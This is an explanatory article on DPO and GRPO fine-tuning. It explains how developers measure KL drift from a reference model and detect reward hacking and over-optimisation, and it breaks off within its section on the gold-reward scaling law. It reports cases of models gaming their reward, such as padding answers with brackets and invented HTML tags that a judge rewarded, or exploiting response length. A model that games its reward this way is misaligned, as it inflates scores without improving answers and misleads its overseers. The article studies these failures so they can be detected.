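# Detecting reward hacking and policy drift in direct preference optimisation and group relative policy optimisation

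## What the two methods optimise, and what a win-rate measures

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) fine-tune a pretrained large language model. Both train the model towards responses that do well on some signal of quality, such as people's choices between two answers or an automatic check of a mathematical result. Developers can keep a frozen copy of the starting model, and both methods offer some way to keep the trained model close to it. The signal only approximates what developers want, so training can raise the score without improving the answers. To detect this, developers measure how far the model has moved from the frozen copy and check its outputs by reading them or using a judge that took no part in training.

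### Policies, preference pairs and KL divergence

A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For each prompt $x$, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses $y$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, call this distribution a policy. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model, usually taken after supervised fine-tuning, when developers train it to imitate good example answers.

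A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, with a label for the better one. The documentation of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, an open-source implementation, gives the prompt "The sky is" with "blue" as the chosen response and "green" as the rejected one. A reward model turns many such choices into numbers. It is a network, often built from a language model, that maps a prompt and a response to a single score $r(x,y)$. Developers commonly fit it under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

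$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

The usual measure of distance between the policy and the reference model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

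The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and the trained policy splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Real models have far too many possible responses for an exact sum, so trainers estimate the divergence from samples.

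### The objective behind both methods

Preference training with a reward model usually aims at a high average reward, less a charge for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient β sets the size of the KL penalty, for which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

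This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by the exponential of reward over β, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. The exponential makes the policy very sensitive to β. If the reference model produces a flawed type of answer once in a thousand tries, and the reward model mistakenly scores it one point above everything else, the best policy at β = 1 produces it about 0.3% of the time. At β = 0.1, the multiplier relative to other answers is $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000, and the flawed answer makes up about 96% of the output. Both policies are correct optima for their values of β, but the reward they are optimised for contains a mistake.

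### DPO: a classification loss on pairs

Before DPO, the standard recipe was to fit a reward model and then run a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) against it. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution makes both steps unnecessary. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

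Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a probability that the chosen response $y_w$ beats the rejected response $y_l$, written entirely in terms of the two models. DPO trains the policy to make the recorded choices as likely as possible:

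$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Direct preference optimisation uses the policy itself as the reward model, with $\beta \log\,(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the implicit reward. Training becomes binary classification over stored preference pairs, with no sampling of new text.

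At the start the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +1 for "blue" and −4 for "green". With β at 0.1, the default in Hugging Face's trainer, the gap in implicit reward is 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. At β = 1, a gap of half a nat between the log-ratios would give the same loss, which is why a larger β should keep the policy closer to the reference model.

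The loss would be the same if the log-ratios were −1 and −6, meaning both answers had become less likely. Hugging Face notes that in practice DPO typically widens the gap by making rejected responses less likely rather than chosen ones more likely. The probability lost by the stored responses moves to other responses, but the loss does not measure which ones. The loss is derived using a KL penalty but contains no KL term, so training neither computes the divergence nor penalises it.

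### GRPO: scoring a group of fresh responses

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a variant of PPO that uses fewer computing resources to train a model on mathematics. PPO needs a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.

One step runs as follows. The current policy writes a group of $G$ responses to a prompt: 64 in DeepSeekMath, and 8 by default in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*. A reward model or a rule, such as a check of the final answer, gives each response a reward $r_i$. The trainer converts each reward into an advantage, its distance from the group's mean in units of the group's standard deviation:

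$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

It then raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one.

Four responses with rewards 1, 3, 3 and 5 have a mean reward of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update discourages the response that scored 1 and encourages the one that scored 5, while the middle two contribute nothing. Rewards of 2.9, 3, 3 and 3.1 produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences. A trivial quirk in the scoring can therefore cause an update as large as a real difference in quality.

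With right-or-wrong rewards, a single success in a group of four gets an advantage of 1.73, whereas each success in an evenly split group gets 1.0. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026), which studies GRPO with a language model as the source of reward, links this to exploitation, because a success gets a larger advantage on hard prompts and every case of exploitation in its experiments arose there. If all the responses in a group get the same reward, the advantage gives no signal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) puts the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems.

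The full objective, which training maximises, is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}\right]$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Clipping this ratio limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the objective on one batch of responses. It does not limit how far the policy can drift from the reference model, because the policy used for comparison is also updated during training, and small changes can add up over many batches. Only the last term, weighted by β, refers to the reference model, and it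 is optional. DeepSeekMath set β to 0.04, while Hugging Face sets it to zero by default and then does not load the reference model.

### What a training run can show

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, place GRPO among the methods that follow the gradient of expected reward and put DPO outside that family. For detecting problems, the practical difference is that GRPO trains on the policy's own responses, whereas DPO trains only on a fixed dataset of response pairs, often written by another model. The implicit rewards in DPO's logs are computed on those stored pairs, so they can improve steadily while the model's own answers get worse. A developer will find this out only by pausing to generate new answers. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues did so after every 100 training steps for each policy.

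GRPO generates and scores the policy's own responses at every step, so they can be inspected for evidence of exploitation throughout training. This loop also reinforces exploitation. When the policy happens to write something that the reward wrongly favours, the next update makes it more common in later groups. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, the flaw that a policy exploited first could be predicted by multiplying how often the policy already produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it. This prediction was correct in all 12 main runs in which exploitation occurred. DPO has no such loop, but it can still learn an accidental regularity in its data, such as chosen responses tending to be longer.

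### Win-rates, proxies and gold measures

Open-ended answers have no answer key, so developers usually evaluate them by comparison. A judge, either a person or a language model, looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better. A model's win-rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its response to that of a fixed opponent. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write it as

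$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(z_m, z_b, x)\big]$$

where $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the responses of the model and the opponent, and $f$ is the judge's probability of preferring the model's. Their benchmark, AlpacaEval, uses 805 prompts with a version of GPT-4 as both opponent and judge. On this definition a model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a result of 60% into 40%.

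A win-rate depends on how ties are counted. *LaoBench* (2025), a test of models in the Lao language, counts a tie as half a win for each side, which *CoArena* (2026) calls the standard approximation. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) counts a tie as a win for neither. With 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses, the first rule gives a win-rate of 55% and the second gives 40%, so a reader needs to know which rule applies before taking 50% as the break-even point.

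A win-rate depends on the judge and the opponent as much as on the model. When Dubois and colleagues asked the same GPT-4 model to be concise and then to be detailed, its AlpacaEval win-rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their length-controlled win-rate aims to remove this sensitivity to length.

The proxy reward is whatever training optimises, whether a reward model, a judge's score or, in DPO, the implicit reward. The gold measure is a better gauge of quality that developers keep out of training. Human judgement is the natural gold measure but is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model to label preferences, trained proxy models on those labels and measured how far the proxy scores diverged from the gold scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated this setup with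 a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A win-rate can serve as a gold measure if its judge was not used in training, but it is a proxy if the same judge supplies the reward.

### Reward hacking, over-optimisation and drift

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in the proxy instead of doing the task better. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)* describes a clear case, in which a model trained on school mathematics problems with a small language model as the judge. The judge saw the true answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Its scores climbed sharply, while accuracy on test problems peaked early. The model had begun to fill its answers with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge rewarded.

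Over-optimisation is a measured pattern in which further training raises the proxy reward while the gold measure stalls or falls. Hacking can cause it, but so can ordinary error in a reward model, without any single trick to find in the outputs. It can also occur without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues saw DPO's win-rate fall slightly late in training and asked whether this was over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later plotted win-rate against KL divergence from the reference model for DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the gold measure. Win-rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased.

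Policy drift is any change in the distribution of responses relative to the reference model, good or bad. Rafailov and colleagues give a benign example. They trained a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone and scored the results with the sentiment classifier that had generated the preference pairs, so the true reward was known. The policies drifted measurably, as intended, and the reviews became more positive.

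Some drift is necessary for any improvement. A policy at zero KL from the reference model gives the same responses with the same probabilities, so no judge could tell the two apart. Aouad and colleagues quantify this in a simplified model, where the gold rewards of possible responses are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$ and the reference model picks among them without regard to reward. A policy $K$ nats from the reference can then improve the average gold reward by at most $s\sqrt{2K}$. Two nats allow a gain of up to two standard deviations, and a gain of four requires at least eight nats. The proof also holds with the sign of the reward reversed, so two nats leave room for an equally large loss.

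## How distance from the reference model is measured during training

Trainers estimate the KL divergence from a sample of the policy's responses. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training (the stage after pretraining), gives code for the usual method. The policy generates responses, and the policy and the reference model each assign a log-probability to every token. The program adds up the differences between the two log-probabilities over each response. The average of these totals over many responses approximates the KL divergence in nats.

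Two trainers can follow this recipe and still report very different distances for the same model. They may use different formulas, measure it per response or per token, or compare the policy with different earlier versions of itself. Some popular trainers compute the distance only if the user asks for it.

### Three estimators

Let $r$ be the probability of a sampled token under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three formulas:

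$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = (r-1) - \log r$$

The first, k1, is the log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence. It is unbiased, so its expected value is the true KL divergence. A single sample is negative when the reference model gives the sampled token a higher probability than the policy does. When the two models are close, the positive and negative values nearly cancel, and the small average is hard to separate from the noise. An estimate from a small batch can fall below zero, although the true KL divergence never does.

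The k2 estimator squares the log-ratio, which removes the negative values but introduces a bias. The bias is tiny when the models are close and grows as they move apart.

The third estimator, k3, adds $r-1$ to k1. Over samples from the policy, $r$ averages exactly 1, because weighting $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ by $\pi$ and summing gives the total probability under the reference model. The added term therefore leaves the average unchanged. It also acts as a control variate, reducing the variance because it tends to be high where $-\log r$ is low. Since $\log r$ never exceeds $r-1$, k3 is never negative.

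Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions with a variance of 1, where the exact KL divergence is known. The table gives each formula's bias and single-sample standard deviation, both relative to the true KL.

| Estimator | Sign of a sample | Bias at KL 0.005 | Std. dev. at KL 0.005 | Bias at KL 0.5 | Std. dev. at KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | either | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
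| k2 | never negative | 0.2% | 1.42 | 25% | 1.73 |
| k3 | never negative | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

At a KL of 0.005 nats, the k1 estimator needs about 40,000 samples to bring its standard error down to a tenth of the true value, while k3 needs about 200. At 0.5 nats, k1 needs about 400 and k3 about 290. The advantage of k3 is large early in training, when the policy has barely moved, and mostly gone by 0.5 nats.

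A small example shows how far the three can disagree. Suppose the policy writes three tokens, with these probabilities under the two models:

| Token | Policy | Reference | $r$ | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.00 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 1.099 | 0.603 | 0.432 |
| Mean | | | | 0.210 | 0.290 | 0.254 |

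The reference model gives the second token a higher probability than the policy does, so that token contributes a negative term to k1 and positive terms to k2 and k3. On the same samples, k2 is 38% higher than k1. Three tokens are far too few for any of the estimators to be accurate, but the example shows why comparing KL values across trainers requires knowing which estimator each one uses.

### Whole responses and single tokens

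The log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. If the three tokens above form a complete response, its probability is 0.09 under the policy and 0.048 under the reference model. Its log-ratio is 0.63, the sum of the k1 column. This is one sample of the sequence KL, and dividing it by the three tokens gives 0.21 per token.

Sequence KL generally grows with length, so a KL value is hard to interpret without the length. A 500-token answer at 0.02 nats per token and a 50-token answer at 0.2 nats per token both come to 10 nats, but the choice of each token has shifted only slightly in the first case, while in the second the model writes noticeably different text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with a target KL of 8 nats in which the policy wrote 24 tokens at a time, or a third of a nat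 per token. Over a 1,000-token answer, 8 nats would be 0.008 per token. A per-token average is also incomplete on its own, because a small average can add up to a large total in a long answer.

Only k1 gives the same total whether a program applies it to each token and adds the results or applies it once to the whole response. For the three-token response, adding the token values of k3 gives 0.76, while applying k3 to the whole-response ratio of 0.533 gives 0.16. Both k3 estimates are unbiased in theory, but the whole-response version can be very noisy.

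Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, estimated the KL divergence from the reference model for GPT-2, an older small model, after tuning it with DPO to write positive film reviews. They used 512 prompts and 4,000 responses to each. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, and whole-response k3 gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54.

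They trace the noise to rare samples, often negative reviews that were likely before tuning but that the tuned model almost never writes. If tuning has made a response 22,000 times less likely, a single occurrence contributes −10 to k1 and about +22,000 to k3. In a batch without such samples, the average of $r$ falls below 1, so k3 is lower than k1 by up to one nat. This difficulty did not appear with Schulman's bell curves, which were close together.

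A more precise method uses both models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary at each position, whereas k1 uses only the sampled token's probabilities. The full probabilities give the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Adding these values along a response sampled from the policy gives an unbiased estimate of the sequence KL that is never negative and varies only with which response is sampled. In the film-review test, this reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11.

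Computing the sum exactly takes a lot of memory, because the program has to hold tens of thousands of probabilities for each token. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) proposes computing it exactly for only the most likely tokens and sampling one token to stand for the rest.

### Measuring distance and penalising it

Monitoring requires an estimator with the correct value, while a penalty requires one with the correct gradient, the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters. An estimator can have one without the other. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the value and gradient of k1, k2 and k3 when the estimator is part of the loss. The gradient of k1 averages zero, so adding k1 to the loss does not systematically pull the policy towards the reference model. The gradient of k2 is correct but its value is biased, while k3 has the correct value but the wrong gradient.

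The reason lies in one line of calculus. The gradient of k3 for a sampled token is $(1-r)\,\nabla\log\pi$. Over the policy's own samples, the first part averages zero. The second part, $-r\,\nabla\log\pi$, turns an average over the policy's samples into an average over the reference model's samples, because $r$ is exactly the ratio between the two. What remains is the gradient of the forward KL:

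$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[-r\,\nabla \log \pi\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla \log \pi\big] = \nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

GRPO normally uses k3 in the loss, so a run with a KL penalty logs the reverse KL but penalises the forward KL. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a type of answer that the reference model gives once in a thousand tries grows to 30% of the policy's output, while all other answers shrink in proportion. The reverse KL is then 1.46 nats and the forward KL 0.35. If the reference model gave that answer only once in a million tries, the reverse KL would be 3.53 nats, but the forward KL would still be about 0.36. This is because the forward KL mainly measures how much probability the reference model's usual answers have lost, and hardly depends on how rare the new answer was.

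It is less clear how much a biased KL gradient matters in training. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, with the KL estimator k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss. Only k1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient for the sequence KL, and training with it was stable. Training with k3 in the loss, as in GRPO, was also stable despite the bias. Training with k1 in the loss was unstable at several values of β, and runs with k3 in the reward collapsed. Across their tests, k1 in the reward produced better models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training subject.

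Using the same β in a DPO run and a GRPO run also does not mean that they will end up equally far from their reference models. DPO works with whole-response log-ratios, whereas GRPO penalises tokens. Zhang and Ba show that under a sequence-level penalty, each token's penalty includes the divergence of all the tokens after it, while under a token-level penalty it includes only the token's own divergence.

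### What GRPO trainers log

TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, computes k3 for each token and averages the penalty over all the tokens in a batch. Its "kl" metric is the average divergence between the policy and the reference model over the generated responses. TRL records this metric only when β is nonzero, so a run with the default of zero has no record of how far the policy has moved.

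The same is true of verl, another open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page, from May 2025, tells users to switch on the KL term for GRPO, but the setting is off by default. When it is on, the default coefficient is 0.001, and users can measure KL with k1, k2, k3 or the full sum over the vocabulary.

Developers who train without the penalty can still measure the distance. Lambert shows a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, in which β is zero but the software still logs the KL to the reference model. Over about a million training episodes, the reward climbs while the KL rises and then wanders, a pattern Lambert calls healthy. In TRL, a nonzero β too small to affect the updates should restore the metric, but this requires keeping a second model in memory. Scoring saved checkpoints after the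 run avoids that extra memory use during training.

Many trainers log a quantity called "approx_kl", which is easy to mistake for drift from the reference model. It usually compares the updated policy with the policy that generated the current batch of responses, to check that a single update was not too large. TRL's "clip_ratio" metrics, which measure how often clipping takes effect in GRPO's objective, also use the policy that generated the batch, not the reference model.

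A policy can drift far from its starting point even if approx_kl stays tiny, because for small changes KL grows with the square of the distance. For example, suppose each update moves the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, as in Schulman's tests, by 0.01 in the same direction. The KL between successive versions is always 0.00005 nats. After 1,000 updates the mean has moved by 10, and the KL to the starting point is 50 nats, a thousand times the sum of the KLs between successive versions. A real policy does not move in a straight line, so its steps partly cancel, but approx_kl does not measure how much.

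The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model can also compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters, because fast generation engines use different numerical precision and hardware shortcuts. Hugging Face warns that this mismatch biases the updates and can destabilise training. Lambert reports that, for agents that take 20 or more turns using tools, drift from the sampling distribution causes more trouble than drift from the starting model. If a KL estimate takes the policy's log-probabilities from one engine and the reference model's from the other, it includes this numerical difference along with any real change in behaviour.

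### Reading drift from DPO's logs

The metrics that Hugging Face documents for its DPO trainer include no KL divergence. They cover the loss, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and the implicit rewards of both. One of them, "rewards/chosen", can nevertheless serve as a rough gauge of drift under a condition that often holds. It is the average implicit reward of the stored chosen responses:

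$$\text{rewards/chosen} = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $p_w$ is the distribution that the chosen responses come from. Adding and subtracting $\log p_w$ inside the average turns it into a difference between two forward divergences:

$$\frac{\text{rewards/chosen}}{\beta} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_w \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_w \,\|\, \pi)$$

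The right-hand side is the reference model's distance from the chosen responses minus the policy's distance from them. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO starts. If that has worked well, the reference model's distribution is close to $p_w$. The first term then almost vanishes, and the second becomes the forward KL between the reference model and the policy. In that case

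$$\text{rewards/chosen} \approx -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

This explains why the chosen responses can become less likely during DPO, although the method is supposed to favour them. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) showed this with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, trained to summarise Reddit posts. When the model was first fine-tuned on the chosen summaries, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries fell during DPO, while the gap between them widened. Without that fine-tuning, the implicit reward of the chosen summaries stayed above zero.

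A positive average log-ratio over the chosen responses shows that the approximation has failed, because it implies a negative KL divergence, which is impossible. Suppose 80% of the chosen responses are of one type, the reference model produces that type half the time, and DPO raises the share to 65%. The average log-ratio is then +0.14, so the approximation gives a forward KL of −0.14 nats, when the true value is 0.05. The approximation can also fail when the average log-ratio is negative. If the reference model fits the chosen responses only partly, the first term cancels some of the second, and the metric understates how far the policy has moved away from those responses.

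Where the condition does hold, rewards/chosen must still be divided by β to give the average log-ratio. A value of −3 means −30 nats at β = 0.1, but −6 nats at β = 0.5. At −30 nats, a typical chosen response has become about ten trillion times less likely than it was under the reference model. Over 300 tokens, that is −0.1 nats per token, so each token is about 10% less likely on average. A large fall in the probability of one exact wording can therefore come from fairly small changes at each token.

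It is better to compute this figure on preference pairs that neither the fine-tuning nor DPO used, since a model can partly memorise its training responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* evaluates the approximation on held-out data.

Even an accurate forward KL can miss a small new habit. If DPO teaches the model a strange phrase that the reference model would hardly ever write, few of the stored responses contain it, so the average barely changes. The reverse KL does increase, but estimating it requires the policy's own responses, which DPO training never generates. The developer therefore has to load each checkpoint, sample answers from it and score them under both models, as in the original DPO paper's plot of reward against KL. This takes little compute compared with training.

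### Steering towards a target KL

A fixed β does not produce a fixed distance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL, written $D^*$ below, and let a controller adjust β after each step according to the measured KL, $D_t$:

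$$e_t = \min\big(0.2,\ \max(-0.2,\ D_t/D^* - 1)\big), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = (1 + 0.1\, e_t)\,\beta_t$$

The error $e_t$ is the relative distance from the target, limited to 20% in either direction. With a target of 8 nats and a measured KL of 12, the relative error is 50%, which the limit cuts to 20%, and β rises by 2%. At 7.2 nats, β falls by 1%. Since no step can change β by more than 2%, doubling it takes at least 35 steps. The limit stops one noisy KL estimate from destabilising the run, but it also makes the controller slow to respond.

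*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run in which this kind of control went wrong. The policy moved far from the initial model, the KL term grew until it dominated the reward, and the reward began to fall midway through training. A controller also does not guarantee that a run ends near its target KL. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control but still had to discard every run that finished above 20 nats, because in the researchers' experience higher values accompanied repetitive text that exploited the reward.

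A working controller holds the KL near the target, so a flat KL curve is no longer evidence that the reward is pushing the policy less. If β keeps climbing while the KL stays at 8 nats, the trainer needs an ever larger penalty to keep the policy from drifting further. Lambert traces adaptive control of β to an early variant of PPO that doubled or halved the coefficient, and notes that TRL has since removed its adaptive controller. Trainers today mostly use a small fixed β or none.

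### References that move

All of these readings assume a frozen reference model. Some methods update it during training, usually by averaging. Zhang and Ba keep a second copy of the parameters, $\theta_{\text{ema}}$, and after each step move it a little towards the current policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{ema}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{ema}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

This exponential moving average lags behind the policy, and the GRPO penalty applies to the distance between the two. Combined with an estimator based on the most likely tokens, this method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of olympiad problems from 50.8% under ordinary GRPO to 53.9%. TRL's DPO trainer also has an option for updating the reference model, "sync_ref_model".

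However, distance from a moving reference levels off even when the policy keeps drifting. If the parameters change by the same amount at every step, the gap between the policy and the average settles at the distance the policy moves in $1/(1-\eta)$ steps, which is 100 steps when η is 0.99. For the bell curve whose mean moves by 0.01 per update, the KL to the moving average approaches 0.5 nats and stays there. After 1,000 updates, the KL to the original curve is 50 nats and still rising. A developer who saw only the KL to the moving average would conclude that the policy had stopped drifting.

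The same thing can happen without averaging. Unless a user supplies another reference model, TRL's DPO trainer uses the model from the start of training. When a developer runs DPO in several rounds, each starting from the last round's result, the implicit rewards restart at zero in each round. Three rounds that each look moderate may add up to a large change that none of the logs records. In both cases, developers can measure the total change by keeping a copy of the original model and comparing against it separately, whatever reference the training loss uses.

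### A monitoring procedure

The following routine works for both DPO and GRPO, including runs with β at zero.

1. **Fix the prompts and the reference model.** Set aside several hundred prompts that training never uses, and keep them the same for every checkpoint. Include awkward ones. In Amini and colleagues' test, the noise in whole-response k3 was far worse for neutral and negative prompts than for prompts that already invited a positive review. Freeze the original model as the reference. Running the procedure on that model before training should give a KL of zero, and any other result reveals a mismatch in the software.

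2. **Generate fresh responses from each checkpoint.** Sampling settings must match the probabilities used for scoring. A temperature below 1, for example, makes likely tokens even more likely, so responses generated that way are not samples from the unadjusted model. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by building their temperature of 0.7 into the initial model, so that sampling and scoring used the same distributions.

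3. **Score every response under both models with the same software.** Save the log-probability of each token, not just the totals. If memory permits, compute the exact KL at each position over the whole vocabulary. Otherwise use k1 for whole responses and keep k3 for tokens.

4. **Record sequence KL and per-token KL together.** The first is the average total per response, and the second is the sum over all responses divided by the number of tokens. If the sequence KL rises while the per-token figure stays flat, the answers may simply be getting longer. That is worth knowing in itself, since length is a common target of exploitation.

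5. **Break the results down by prompt and by length.** An average over all prompts can conceal a large shift on one kind of question. For length, the researchers behind *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* fitted a straight line predicting each response's log-ratio from its number of tokens, on held-out prompts. The share of variation that the line explains indicates how far the model's preferences have come to depend on length. It was much higher for their 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones.

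6. **Look at the tail.** If 990 of 1,000 responses have a log-ratio of 1 nat and the other 10 have 60, the mean is only 1.6. Record the 99th percentile and the maximum as well, and read the responses with the highest values, because these are the ones the reference model would have been least likely to write.

7. **Keep a fixed set of the reference model's own responses.** Generate them once and score them under every checkpoint. The average log-ratio, with its sign reversed, is the forward KL, and it shows which of the original model's answers the policy has stopped giving. Unlike rewards/chosen, it does not depend on how closely the preference data resemble the reference model's output.

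## The view that rising KL warns of over-optimisation

To decide what KL value should cause concern, developers commonly set a KL budget, a maximum distance from the reference model, and distrust any run that exceeds it. Aouad and colleagues call this the "consensus recipe" against over-optimisation. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and KL tracks how far the policy has moved, so a high KL should indicate that the proxy reward and the gold measure are about to diverge.

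### A law for gold reward

The best-known evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The proxy reward models had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained policies against these proxies using PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score as each policy moved away from its starting point. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

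One formula fitted these curves well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficient $a$ governs the early gain, and $b$ governs how quickly the gain erodes with distance. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

$$R'(d) = a - b\ln d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\,a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

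With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the peak is at $d^* = e$, or about 2.72, where the KL is about 7.4 nats and the gain is 1.36 standard deviations.

Dividing $R(d)$ by its peak value removes both coefficients, so the shape of the curve is the same for every run that follows the law:

| KL, as a multiple of the KL at the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 100% |
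| 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0% |

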